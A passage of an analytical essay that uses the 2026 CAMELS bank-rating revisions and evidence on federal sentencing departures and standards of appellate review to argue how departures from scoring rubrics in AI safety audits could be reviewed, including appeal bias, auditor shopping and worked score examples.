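American bank regulators are having this argument now. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), where federal and state regulators agree on common standards, proposed revising the CAMELS bank rating system for the first time in 30 years. The proposal would make ratings depend more on a bank's finances and less on its policies, procedures and paperwork.

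Most of the changes affect the management component. The FFIEC analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found signs that management had influenced the composite rating more than any other component, especially in recent years. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) would remove four of the factors that examiners consider when they rate management:

- the depth of the management team and its plans for succession;
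- how managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors;
- their willingness to serve the community's legitimate banking needs;
- the bank's overall performance and risk profile, because other ratings cover these.

It would also delete an instruction to give management "special consideration" in the composite rating. Examiners could generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could still give a 3 or worse for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of the law.

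Under the current text, examiners base their ratings on the listed factors but are "not limited to" them, so an examiner who considers another factor is using judgement within the rubric. Under the proposal, considering another factor would be a departure. It would require exceptional circumstances or evolving business practices, and the factor would have to be critical to assessing the bank's condition or risks. The examiner would also have to document and explain the factor.

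The main argument for the change is predictability. Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) quotes the FFIEC's chair, Michelle Bowman, calling it a "decisive shift toward transparency, quantitative factors, and predictability". Banks can't easily prepare for an examination if they don't know what will count, and a bad rating is expensive. According to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), a management rating worse than 2 can stop a bank's parent company from using its full powers to enter other financial businesses. The FFIEC also cites research in which lending grew much more slowly at banks after a downgrade, so if the downgrade was over paperwork that posed no real danger, customers lose loans for no good reason.

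Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), wanted to go further. He was concerned that examiners often lower the management rating for problems they have already counted elsewhere. For example, they might mark down a bank with many bad loans once for asset quality and again for the managers who approved the loans. In a statement quoted by ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026), he said that each component must provide "distinct, incremental value".

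Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026) summarises an objection in the public comments that the new threshold could replace examiners' forward-looking judgement with a lagging indicator. Losses usually appear in a bank's accounts well after the bad decisions that caused them. If managers ignore repeated warnings about risky lending while profits are still high, a poor management rating might be the first sign of trouble under the current system. Under the proposal, the examiner could no longer count the ignored warnings as a separate factor, and would generally need to find that weak risk management had already produced a material financial risk.

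The FFIEC acknowledges in its notice that the revisions might reduce the information in ratings, but calls this "unlikely". It cites Correia and colleagues' finding that current ratings predict bank failures better than balance sheets alone. This finding gives the critics some support, although supervisors partly decide which banks fail.

The FFIEC also asked whether a less than satisfactory management rating should be "rare" when all the other components are satisfactory. Making it rare would be a much more serious loss, because a management rating is most informative when it differs from the others. If it always followed them, it would have none of the distinct value that Gould wants. The better way to prevent double counting is to stop examiners from lowering two ratings for one problem. They could still lower the management rating for a problem that hasn't yet reached the accounts.

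The proposed threshold is also one-sided, because an examiner needs to find material financial risk to give a 3 but not to give a 2. Yet in the study by Beyhaghi and colleagues, lenient ratings preceded more bad loans. Suppose a rule in the earlier model stopped auditors from deducting points but let them add points with a weight of 0.64. If their intended adjustments followed a bell curve, scores would be about 2.6 points too high on average. The average squared error would be 43.5, halfway between the error under a ban on departures and the error under limited departures in both directions. Limits on departures should normally apply to raising scores as well as lowering them.

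Even supporters of predictability may be disappointed, because the proposal doesn't define "material financial risk". Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all expected this to cause problems. Debevoise thinks the requirement will probably make ratings more rigorous but also notes the missing definition. Examiners who used to disagree about which factors mattered could instead disagree about what counts as material, much as nuclear inspectors disagree about what could become a "more significant safety concern".

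A rule like this would be riskier for AI audits. A bank's published quarterly figures usually get worse before it fails, but no measure of an AI developer reliably worsens before a serious accident. Weak controls and ignored warnings may be the only early signs an auditor sees. The requirement to document and explain extra factors would suit AI audits better. It takes little effort, and after some years researchers could compare the recorded departures with later incidents.

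The FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions on 4 December and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. The final version keeps the basic structure of CAMELS and the focus on material financial risk, but the announcement doesn't list the changes from the May proposal. Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, describes the revisions as the latest of several steps under the Trump administration to give nonfinancial considerations less weight in bank supervision.

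The revisions don't take effect automatically. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the existing system until it adopts changes, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026). If other agencies adopt the revisions at different times, a state-chartered bank could have one examination under the old rules and the next under the new ones. Its rating could then change because of the bank, the examiner or the rubric, and readers couldn't tell which from the rating alone.

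## Standards of review, and what happened when US sentencing law changed them

A regulator that lets auditors depart from a rubric can have someone else check the departures and overturn the bad ones. The effect of this review depends partly on the standard of review, which is the rule for how far the reviewer should defer to the auditor's decision.

Suppose a rubric's composite rule gives a developer a C, but the auditor reports a B because an outside team spent a month attacking the developer's safeguards and failed to break them. A reviewer could judge this departure by any of five standards, listed here from least to most deferential:

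- Deciding afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review: the reviewer works out the grade independently, and if the answer is a C, the grade becomes a C.
- Weight of the evidence: the reviewer asks whether the evidence as a whole favours the auditor's findings.
- Reasonableness: the reviewer asks whether a careful auditor could have given a B, even if the reviewer would have preferred a C.
- Abuse of discretion: the reviewer overturns the B only if the auditor went badly wrong, for instance by ignoring a major fact or giving a grade that nobody could defend.
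- A bare check for reasons: the reviewer confirms that the auditor gave a reason, without asking whether it is a good one.

A reviewer can apply different standards to different parts of one decision. American appeals courts typically decide questions of law afresh, overturn findings of fact only for clear error, and review the balancing of factors for abuse of discretion, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. A reviewer of the auditor's B might decide afresh whether the rubric allows this kind of departure, but defer to the auditor on how much credit the test deserved.

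The middle standards are hard to keep apart. In *United States v. Gardellini* (2008), the D.C. Circuit wrote that appeals courts review sentences for abuse of discretion and, on substance, only for "unreasonableness", which combines two of the listed standards.

### A numerical guideline and judges chosen by lot

Federal sentencing in the United States provides unusually good evidence on whether the standard of review matters. Judges start from a numerical guideline but may depart from it, and the standard for reviewing departures changed several times between 1996 and 2007. Most federal courts assign cases by some kind of random draw, so judges in the same courthouse should see similar cases over time. If one judge gives longer sentences than the rest, the difference probably comes from the judge.

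Before the federal sentencing guidelines, judges could choose almost any sentence the statute allowed, and appeals courts rarely interfered. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) describes a 1974 study in which judges read identical reports on defendants. One judge gave a defendant three years, and another gave the same person twenty. Congress responded in 1984 by creating the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines apply to federal crimes committed since November 1987.

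Under the guidelines, a judge first assigns the crime to one of 43 offence levels. Trespass starts at level 4 and kidnapping at level 32. The judge then raises or lowers the level for facts such as the size of a loss, the use of a gun or the defendant's acceptance of responsibility. Points for earlier convictions put the defendant in one of six criminal history categories. Each combination of level and category has a range in months, and the top of the range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25%, whichever is greater.

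The US sentencing guidelines are close to a complete rubric, with criteria, weights and a rule for combining them. A judge who gives a sentence outside the guideline range is departing from the rubric, like an auditor who overrides the composite rating. A judge who decides how much money a fraudster took is exercising judgement within the rubric.

Two earlier studies that Yang cites measured the effect of the first guidelines. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the expected difference between two judges fell from 17% of the sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the judge's identity explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later. These shares are small because most of the variation comes from the crimes. On both measures, guidelines that judges treated as binding cut the differences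 between judges by between a third and a half.

### How the law changed from 1996 to 2007

| Start of period | Status of the guidelines | Review of departures |
|---|---|---|
| *Koon*, 1996 | Binding unless the case had unusual features | Abuse of discretion |
| PROTECT Act, April 2003 | As before, with fewer permitted reasons to depart | Afresh, for downward departures |
| *Booker*, January 2005 | Advisory | Reasonableness, not yet explained |
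| *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, December 2007 | Advisory, even for judges who disagree with the guideline's policy | Abuse of discretion |

In *Koon v. United States*, the Supreme Court told appeals courts to overturn a departure only if the trial judge had abused their discretion. Congress came to think this standard allowed too many short sentences, particularly for sex offences against children. The PROTECT Act limited the reasons for departing and required appeals courts to decide afresh whether a downward departure was justified.

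Many trial judges resented the new standard. Goldstein (2004), in *Review of Sentencing Departures*, quotes Judge Harrington, who withdrew from a case rather than impose the sentence an appeals court had prescribed. He had presided over two complex jury trials and thought he understood the case well. Fresh review, he wrote, "renders the trial judge superfluous". An AI auditor who has spent months inside a company might object in the same way to fresh review by someone who has only read the file.

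The guidelines had required judges to lengthen sentences based on facts that no jury had found. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. As the D.C. Circuit explains, the justices could have kept the guidelines binding and had juries find those facts, but over four dissents they made the guidelines advisory instead. It helps researchers that no recent shift in how judges sentenced prompted the change.

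In the terms used earlier for rubric strength, *Booker* moved the guidelines from presumptive to something like "comply or explain". Judges still had to calculate and consider the range, but they no longer had to show that the case had unusual features before departing from it.

Three decisions in 2007 settled what "reasonableness" meant. In *Rita*, the Supreme Court let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable, which gave cautious judges a safe option. In *Gall*, it barred them from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012), *Gall* also applied the deferential abuse-of-discretion standard to every sentence, including those "significantly outside" the range. Large departures still needed better reasons than small ones (Federal Judicial Center, *An Outline of Selected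 Appellate Cases After Gall and Kimbrough*, 2008).

*Kimbrough* concerned the guidelines for crack cocaine, which punished a given weight of crack as severely as 100 times that weight of powder cocaine. The Supreme Court held that a judge could depart from the guideline because the judge considered it bad policy. This is a much wider freedom than departing because a case is unusual, and an auditor with the same freedom could drop a criterion for every developer. The Court did suggest that such departures might deserve closer review in ordinary cases.

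### What happened to differences between judges

*Do Standards of Review Matter* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) is the most direct test of the effect of appellate review. If judges worry about appeals courts overturning their sentences, the paper reasons, then sentences from judges with different views should differ more when review becomes more deferential. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than those appointed by Republican presidents, and the gap grew significantly under deferential review.

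Judges appointed before the guidelines existed did not follow the pattern. They departed more often and gave shorter sentences than their colleagues, but this gap did not depend significantly on the standard of review. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges less if they have little respect for the system behind it. Their comparison misses disagreement between judges appointed by the same party, so it covers only part of the variation.

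Ryan Scott's 2010 study, an early look at overall differences between judges, covered 2,262 cases that ten Boston judges sentenced from 2001 to 2008. According to Yang, Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. Some judges still sentenced below the range in about 16% of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53%. But Scott acknowledged that several of his statistical models were too weak to rule out chance. Yang also found that differences between judges grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

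Yang's own study covers the whole country. The Commission's data leave out judges' names, so she matched its records to two other datasets by details such as the month, the offence and the length of the sentence. This linked judges to 636,063 cases from 2000 to 2009. She then checked whether judges in the same courthouse had defendants of similar age, sex, race, education and family size, as they should if cases were assigned randomly. After dropping courthouses that failed this check or had too few cases, she had 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses.

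The main result is the standard deviation of the judges' effects on sentence length, after adjusting for offence level, criminal history and other details. It shows how much longer a defendant's sentence is under a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. The last column shows the same measure for how often judges sentence below the guideline range, excluding cases in which prosecutors asked for a reduction because the defendant had helped them. The 95% margins are in brackets.

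| Period | All sentences, months | Cases without a mandatory minimum, months | Judges' own downward departures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Koon* | 2.6 (2.0–3.5) | 1.6 (1.1–2.3) | 4.3 (3.5–5.2) |
| PROTECT Act | 4.0 (3.1–5.1) | 3.2 (2.6–3.9) | 3.2 (2.5–4.2) |
| *Booker* | 4.7 (3.9–5.5) | 2.4 (1.9–3.0) | 5.9 (5.1–6.8) |
| *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 (4.5–6.2) | 3.3 (2.8–3.9) | 7.4 (6.5–8.6) |

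If the judges' effects follow a bell curve, as Yang assumes, two judges picked at random from a courthouse would have differed by about three months on average in the *Koon* period and six after *Gall*. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that the differences doubled.

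However, the doubling is measured against the *Koon* period. About half of the increase had already happened under the PROTECT Act, when the guidelines were still binding and review was at its strictest. In cases without a mandatory minimum, nearly all of it had. Because the increase began two years before *Booker*, it is hard to attribute all of it to that decision.

The figures for departures fit the theory better. Judges' departure rates varied least when appeals courts reviewed departures afresh, and most after *Gall*. So strict review may have made judges depart at more similar rates without making their sentences more similar. That could happen if judges differed more in where they sentenced within the guideline range, or in how far they departed from it.

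The U.S. Sentencing Commission's own figures (2019) also show growing differences between judges, though with exceptions. The Commission examined judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. The spread between judges grew in 23 of the cities from the *Booker* period to the *Gall* period, though the Commission says the trend slowed after 2011. In Oklahoma City, the spread fell from 32.1 percentage points to 6.9, according to Law360. Nora Demleitner, who edits the *Federal Sentencing Reporter*, questioned the Commission's conclusion that a sentence in most cities increasingly depends on the judge.

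More recent data come from TRAC, a Syracuse University centre that collects federal records. Its *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median sentences of 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. The gap between judges exceeded 60 months in five courthouses, and there was no gap in seven. Some of the large gaps may be due to chance, because a judge needed only 50 cases to qualify and a courthouse with many judges is more likely to have an extreme one. The comparison covers only the advisory system, with no figures from before *Booker*, so it doesn't show what the change in the law did.

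Sentences varied more by district than by judge. Yang estimated that a district one standard deviation harsher than average added 7.8 months to a sentence in the *Koon* period and 11.3 months after *Gall*. Differences in the crimes could explain part of this, since defendants are not randomly assigned to districts. But local habits also seem to be strong. *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, a study of drug trafficking cases, concludes that courts largely absorbed the reforms into established local practice.

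### Was it the advisory status or the weaker review?

A clean experiment would try binding and advisory guidelines, each with strict and with deferential review. History supplied three of these four combinations, and possibly the fourth:

| | Strict review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding guidelines** | PROTECT Act | *Koon* |
| **Advisory guidelines** | Perhaps *Booker*, 2005–07 | *Gall* |

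The top row is the best test of the effect of review alone. When Congress made review stricter in the PROTECT Act, the spread in judges' own downward departures fell from 4.3 to 3.2 points. But the margins of error overlap, and the Act also shortened the list of permitted reasons for departing, which could have reduced the spread too.

The right-hand column shows what happened when the guidelines' status changed but the nominal standard of review remained abuse of discretion. The spread rose from 4.3 to 7.4 points, about three times the change in the left-hand column. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that making the guidelines advisory mattered more than changing the standard of review.

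Under *Koon*, an appeals court could check a departure against guidelines that bound the judge. Under *Gall*, it applied the same standard to sentences given under advisory guidelines, so it had much less to check against. How much review constrains a judge therefore depends partly on how binding the rule is. *Empirical Questions and Evidence in Rita* (2007) argued at the time that the discretion *Booker* returned to judges would in turn depend on how rigorous the new standards of review turned out to be.

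*Gall* also came more than four years after the *Koon* period ended, and the judges changed in that time. In Yang's data, judges appointed after *Booker* were about 4.6 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to depart downwards on their own initiative, and 2.4 points more likely to depart upwards. They had never worked under binding guidelines, so the guideline range may have influenced them less.

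We could learn more from the fourth combination if people agreed on which standard of review applied between 2005 and 2007. Yang treats those years as a time when appeals courts still decided afresh. If she is right, the jump in departures straight after *Booker* came only from the guidelines becoming advisory. But the D.C. Circuit traces review for unreasonableness to *Booker* itself, which would mean that the guidelines' status and the standard of review changed on the same day. Many judges were probably unsure of the standard at the time, so neither reading lets us cleanly separate the effects of the two changes.

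Yang calculates that appeals courts reversed or sent back 36% of the cases that raised *Booker* sentencing issues in 2006 and 26% in 2008. This suggests that the 2007 decisions loosened review, though lawyers may also have brought different appeals. But the Supreme Court decided *Kimbrough* on the same day as *Gall*, giving judges a new reason to depart from the guidelines, so the rise from 5.9 to 7.4 points can't be attributed to looser review alone.

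Differences in departures were larger under the combination of advisory guidelines and weaker review. Fischman and Schanzenbach's study makes it likely that review has its own effect, but nobody can reliably say how large each effect was. Counting reversals wouldn't settle this, because most of review's effect may come before any appeal. Bibas and Schanzenbach argue that the threat of reversal constrains judges when they choose the sentence.

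### Prosecutors and changing caseloads

Some of the differences that studies attribute to judges come from prosecutors. Congress has set mandatory minimum sentences for many drug and gun crimes, and *Booker* left them binding. A prosecutor can stop a lenient judge from going below the minimum by charging one of these crimes, and can add the charge after learning who the judge is.

If prosecutors ignored the judge's identity, random assignment would give all judges in a courthouse about the same share of such cases. Yang found that the shares differed, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points in the *Koon* period and 3.5 after *Gall*. She infers that prosecutors charged some defendants more severely to limit judges they expected to be lenient.

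Leaving out cases with a mandatory minimum, about a third of the total, reduces the spread in sentence length by 19% to 49%, depending on the period. Part of this drop occurs because the excluded cases have longer sentences, which can differ by more months. The spread in judges' own downward departures after *Gall* is 7.4 points with or without these cases. Prosecutors may therefore account for much of the growth in sentence differences, but not for why judges came to differ so much in how often they departed.

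Changing caseloads are another possible cause. The average fraud sentence rose from 13 months in the *Koon* period to 25 in the *Gall* period, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fraud Offenses*, partly because the guidelines became harsher and partly because the frauds became larger. A judge who was always 10% harsher than average would have added 1.3 months in the first period and 2.5 in the second.

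This objection works for fraud but not for sentencing as a whole. Average sentences across all crimes were fairly stable before *Booker* and fell afterwards, so longer sentences can't explain the wider spread. Yang also adjusted for the offence level, which removes much of the effect of more serious crimes. But the adjustment also removes differences in how judges set that level, such as when one judge tends to find that a fraudster took more money than a colleague would. Yang's figures therefore leave out much of the judgement involved in applying the rubric.

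### Did the extra freedom improve sentences?

A smaller spread in sentences is not always an improvement. If a drug courier and the head of the gang both receive a ten-year mandatory minimum, a study of consistency will count their sentences as uniform. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* notes that critics objected to the old guidelines' reliance on easily measured factors, such as drug weight. A judge who departs from the guidelines because the courier knew little about the plan adds to the measured disagreement, but may well be right.

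Appeals courts defend deference on the grounds that the trial judge has seen the defendant and knows the details. In *Appellate Review of Sentences*, O'Hear takes this claim seriously but thinks most critics have not addressed it. They complain that each judge makes their own law, but don't ask whether deference produces sentences that better fit the case. He proposes a sliding scale, with closer review in general and more deference where local circumstances matter most.

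In the Commission's 2010 survey of judges, 75% said that the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Baron-Evans and Kate Stith also defend the advisory system. Judges are well placed to see where a guideline works badly, but few professionals would choose to have less discretion, so the survey is weak evidence about the quality of sentences.

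Studies disagree about whether racial gaps in sentencing grew after *Booker*. *Free at Last* (Yang, 2012) found that the gap between the sentences of black and white defendants almost doubled after the decision, growing by nearly two months, and that gaps appeared after periods of more deferential review. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2010) also reported that the gap between black and white men grew steadily. But the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes another study that found "no convincing evidence" of a larger gap after *Booker* or the later cases. That study found a small fall in disparity immediately after *Booker*, so the disagreement may depend on how researchers separate the decision's effect from slower trends.

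Differences of this kind would not appear in a judge's average severity. Cohen and Yang (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied about half a million defendants from 1999 to 2015 and found that Republican appointees, compared with Democratic ones, gave black defendants longer sentences than similar white defendants. This is pattern noise with a consistent direction. A reviewer who read the sentences one at a time could find each one reasonable and not notice the difference.

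Review could also have improved the guidelines. Gertner (2021), in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review*, argues that appeals courts were well placed to criticise the guidelines and explain what a good sentence outside them looks like, but "largely abdicated" both roles. Gertner is a former trial judge who had herself used the freedom to sentence outside the guidelines, but her complaint is still useful to audit designers. A reviewer who only approves or rejects departures from a rubric misses the chance to learn from them about the rubric itself.

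### Would auditors respond in the same way?

Judges seem to depart from sentencing guidelines in more similar ways when an appeals court is likely to overturn them. Whether auditors would do the same depends on how a reversal would affect them. A trial judge who is reversed gets extra work and some embarrassment, and may be less likely to be promoted, but keeps the job and salary. If a reviewer overturns an auditor's score for being too generous, the auditor might even attract clients, unless the regulator can suspend it.

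How auditors get their cases matters more. When judges are assigned at random, a defendant may get a harsh one, but harsh and lenient judges balance out across many defendants. Developers, however, can choose their auditors. Suppose five audit firms differ in severity, with a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If a regulator assigned them at random, scores would be right on average. If every developer knew which firm was the most lenient and hired it, scores would average almost 6 points too high. Like the shared bias in the earlier model, this error would not show up as disagreement.

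An advisory rubric for AI audits would probably also have less influence than the guidelines had after *Booker*. Most judges in 2005 had spent years treating the range as binding, and the newer judges who had not done so departed from it more. No AI auditor has worked under a binding rubric. The large differences between court districts suggest that each audit firm would develop its own habits, and reviewing individual departures might not change those habits much.

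Judges can also learn from one another because they work in public. After *Booker*, Judge Jack Weinstein began publishing his reasons for every sentence. He did this partly to keep his own sentencing consistent, he writes in a note to Guentert and Gerber's *A Judge's Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker*. In *United States v. Whigham*, a federal judge in Massachusetts compared the defendant with others arrested in the same police sweep and treated colleagues' sentences as a form of precedent. The government objected that this would increase disparity and cited Scott's study. Auditors could build a similar body of precedent only if they could read each other's reasons. A high-level summary or a report with its evidence removed would not give them enough detail.

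Finally, appeals courts in criminal cases hear about departures in both directions, because the government can challenge a sentence below the range and the defendant can challenge one above it. In an AI safety audit, the developer has reason to contest a harsh grade but not a generous one, and outsiders who might think a grade too generous will seldom see the full report. If review begins only when someone complains, auditors would learn that lenient departures from the rubric are safer than harsh ones.

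## Who could review departures in AI audits, and by what standard

### How banks appeal their ratings

Bank supervision is the closest working precedent for reviewing an AI auditor's score, because American banks have been able to appeal their ratings since 1995. A 1994 statute required each federal regulator to provide an "independent intra-agency appellate process" for its examiners' most important conclusions, including ratings, the classification of large loans, and whether a bank has set aside enough money for loans that may go bad.

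Each regulator built its own appeals process. An ombudsman decides appeals at the OCC, while the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, set up committees. In *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015), the law professor Julie Andersen Hill studied these processes using appeal records up to 2012 and interviews with senior regulators. She found that the regulators disagreed on which conclusions an institution could appeal and on the standard of review. A bank's chances could therefore depend on which agency had examined it, even though the appeals were meant to correct inconsistent ratings.

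Few institutions appealed. The OCC's ombudsman issued 157 decisions, the FDIC's committee 63 and the NCUA's committee six. The Federal Reserve decided 25 appeals from 2001 onward, and Hill had no data for earlier years. Together, the four regulators issued about 14 decisions a year, though they examine thousands of institutions annually. Even if they carried out only 5,000 examinations a year, fewer than three in every 1,000 led to a decision. Institutions that did appeal seldom won. The NCUA's committee overturned only one conclusion, a refusal to reimburse a $5,000 grant.

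These figures could mean that examiners are nearly always right, or that banks think an appeal is pointless, or risky because the same agency will examine them again. One credit union complained that an examiner had introduced himself as "The Liquidator" and had retaliated when it appealed its rating, although the regulator's inspector general dismissed the claims. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because regulators keep some of the decisions secret.

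Hill proposed three remedies: an appeal body separate from the examination staff, *de novo* review of every rating, and publication of the decisions with the institution's identity removed. The published decisions would have to be complete enough for other banks to learn how the agency interprets its rules.

Courts provide little extra help. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), a federal appeals court accepted that a CAMELS rating affects a bank's insurance premium, which gives the bank a stake in disputing it. But the court did not think a rating was a final decision, so a bank usually has to wait until an agency uses the rating against it. Phillips points out in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* that a bank suing over its premium could force the FDIC to defend a rating the OCC gave, because the FDIC uses the OCC's ratings to set premiums. Similarly, if a state fined an AI developer based on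 an audit, the state could have to defend a score that it had not worked out and might not fully understand.

### When only the dissatisfied appeal

Appeals can make bank ratings more accurate but also bias them in the banks' favor, because banks appeal ratings they think are too harsh and nobody appeals ratings that are too lenient. Suppose examiners rate 100 banks, and give 20 of them a rating one notch too good and another 20 a rating one notch too bad. If half of the harshly rated banks appeal and win, the number of wrong ratings falls from 40 to 30. But 20 of the remaining mistakes are lenient and only 10 are harsh, so the average rating is now a tenth of a notch too good. That is about as large as the gap between federal and state bank examiners' ratings.

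In American banking the direct effect of appeals must be tiny, because so few banks appeal and most of them lose. The indirect effect could be larger if examiners round ratings in a bank's favor to avoid a dispute. Counting appeals can't measure this, since the rounding happens before anyone could appeal.

The more seriously the reviewer takes appeals, the more they push ratings upward. Hill's preferred standard would be fairer to banks that deserved better ratings because it would correct more of the ratings that were too low, but it would not correct any that were too high. An AI regulator that copied it would need another way to find scores that are too high.

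### Five arrangements

There are at least five ways to check an AI auditor's departures. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Timing | Cost | Errors it catches best | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons for each departure | With the audit report | A few days of the auditor's time | Departures with weak reasons | Generous grading within the rubric |
| Second reviewer | Before the report comes out | A few weeks of an expert's time | Slips, and scores too high or too low on the evidence collected | Evidence the first auditor never found |
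| Appeal by the developer | After the result | Low if appeals are rare | Scores that are too low | Scores that are too high |
| Re-performance of a random sample | Months later | Close to that of a second audit | Errors in both directions, including missed evidence | Errors in audits outside the sample |
| Suspension or loss of licence | After serious or repeated failures | Low, until a regulator uses it | Gross carelessness or dishonesty | Ordinary mistakes |

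Publishing the reasons for departures takes fewer resources than the other options and makes most of them easier. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Some reasons will be confidential, for instance if an auditor marks a developer down for an unfixed security hole. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Even a heavily redacted report could state the kind of departure and how many points it added or subtracted, since these details would seldom help an attacker.

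A second reviewer can correct a score before anyone relies on it. The reviewer should grade the evidence before seeing the first auditor's grades, as King County's food inspectors filled in separate forms before comparing them. But a reviewer who only reads the file depends on what the first auditor put in it. If AI audits resemble the transparency index, where searches for evidence differed more than scores did, that reviewer would miss the larger source of disagreement.

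Re-performance can catch missing evidence because the second team collects its own. California's ten-year retention rule for audit records would help, but to repeat a test, the developer would also have to keep a working copy of the model, with the filters and instructions it had at the time of the audit.

A second team's audit could be expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the access, and the model came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A second auditor with the same arrangement would depend on the developer for both its budget and its tools, so agreement between the two audits would be less reassuring.

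Re-performing only part of an audit would cost less. In an audit with 40 criteria, a second team could re-score every criterion where the first team departed from the rubric, plus eight others picked at random. With six developers each audited once a year, the random picks would add 48 comparisons a year. Comparisons from the same audit firm share that firm's habits, so these would provide less information than 48 separate audits, but they would show which criteria teams most often score differently.

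If a review happens after publication, a successful appeal could correct the score of a system that nobody uses any more, because a developer may replace its model within months. The corrected score would still be useful for judging the auditor.

### One score under five standards

Suppose the rubric gives a developer 72 points and the pass mark is 70. The auditor finds that the model can talk users into revealing their passwords, a danger the rubric omits. The auditor therefore lowers the score to 65, and the developer fails.

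To review this departure properly, somebody needs to know where the seven points came from. The auditor could have added a criterion for manipulation with a weight of 20%, reduced the other weights in proportion, and given the developer 37 out of 100 on the new criterion:

0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 37 = 65

The reviewer can now examine the weight and the grade separately. If the auditor had simply replaced the 72 with a 65, the reviewer could only agree or disagree with the total.

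Whether the 65 stands depends on what is wrong with it and on the standard of review. In the first row of the table, the reviewer accepts the grade of 37 but thinks the new criterion deserves a weight of only 5%. The other rows concern the developer's monitoring records, which suggest that the developer would have caught most of the manipulation.

| What the reviewer concludes | Deciding afresh | Weight of the evidence | Reasonableness | Abuse of discretion | Bare check for reasons |
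|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grade is right but the weight is too high | Falls | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The monitoring records slightly outweigh the auditor's tests | Falls | Falls | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The records clearly favour the developer, but the auditor preferred two staff interviews | Falls | Falls | Falls | Probably stands | Stands |
| The auditor had the records and never opened them | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Stands |

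In the first row, a reviewer who decides afresh changes the score to 70.25, and the developer passes. No evidence about this developer can prove that manipulation deserves 5% rather than 20%, so the reviewer has replaced one opinion with another. Fresh review of the weights might still be worthwhile if a single body reviews every audit, because that body could give manipulation the same weight for all developers. If each audit has a different reviewer, the inconsistency would come from the reviewers instead of the auditors.

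The grade of 37 is different because it depends on tests, records and interviews that the auditor may have spent months on. A reviewer with a few weeks should be slower to replace it. Under a sensible mixed standard, the reviewer would decide afresh whether the rubric allows the departure and what weight it gets, but would ask only whether the grade is reasonable. The reviewer should also check the arithmetic, without deferring to the auditor.

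The auditor's verdict may hold even if the score is wrong. The new criterion, manipulation, has a weight of 20%, so any grade below 62 on it leaves the developer under the pass mark of 70. A reviewer who thinks the developer deserves 55 would raise the total to 68.6, which still fails. Reviewers could save a lot of work by first calculating how wrong the auditor's grade would have to be to change the verdict.

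In the reverse case, the rubric gives the developer 65, and the auditor raises the score to 72 because of a good safeguard that the rubric omits. If the safeguard were added as a new criterion weighted at 20%, it would need a score of 100 to bring the total to 72, and at least 90 to reach the pass mark of 70. A reviewer should find this suspicious, since few safeguards are flawless. If the safeguard deserves an 80, the total is 68 and the developer fails.

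In principle, the five standards apply equally to raised and lowered scores. Under abuse of discretion, a reviewer would overturn either kind of score if the auditor never opened the records that contradict it. But if review depends on an appeal by the developer, the developer will appeal the lowered score of 65 and not the raised score of 72. The raised score then goes unreviewed and stands, however poor its reasons and however strict the standard.

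A regulator could fix much of this by requiring a second reviewer whenever a departure moves a score across the pass mark in either direction. There should be few such cases. Some auditors might then avoid visible departures and grade several criteria a little more generously until the total reaches 70, so the rule should cover every score within a few points of the pass mark, whether or not the auditor departed from the rubric.

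### Developers that shop for an auditor

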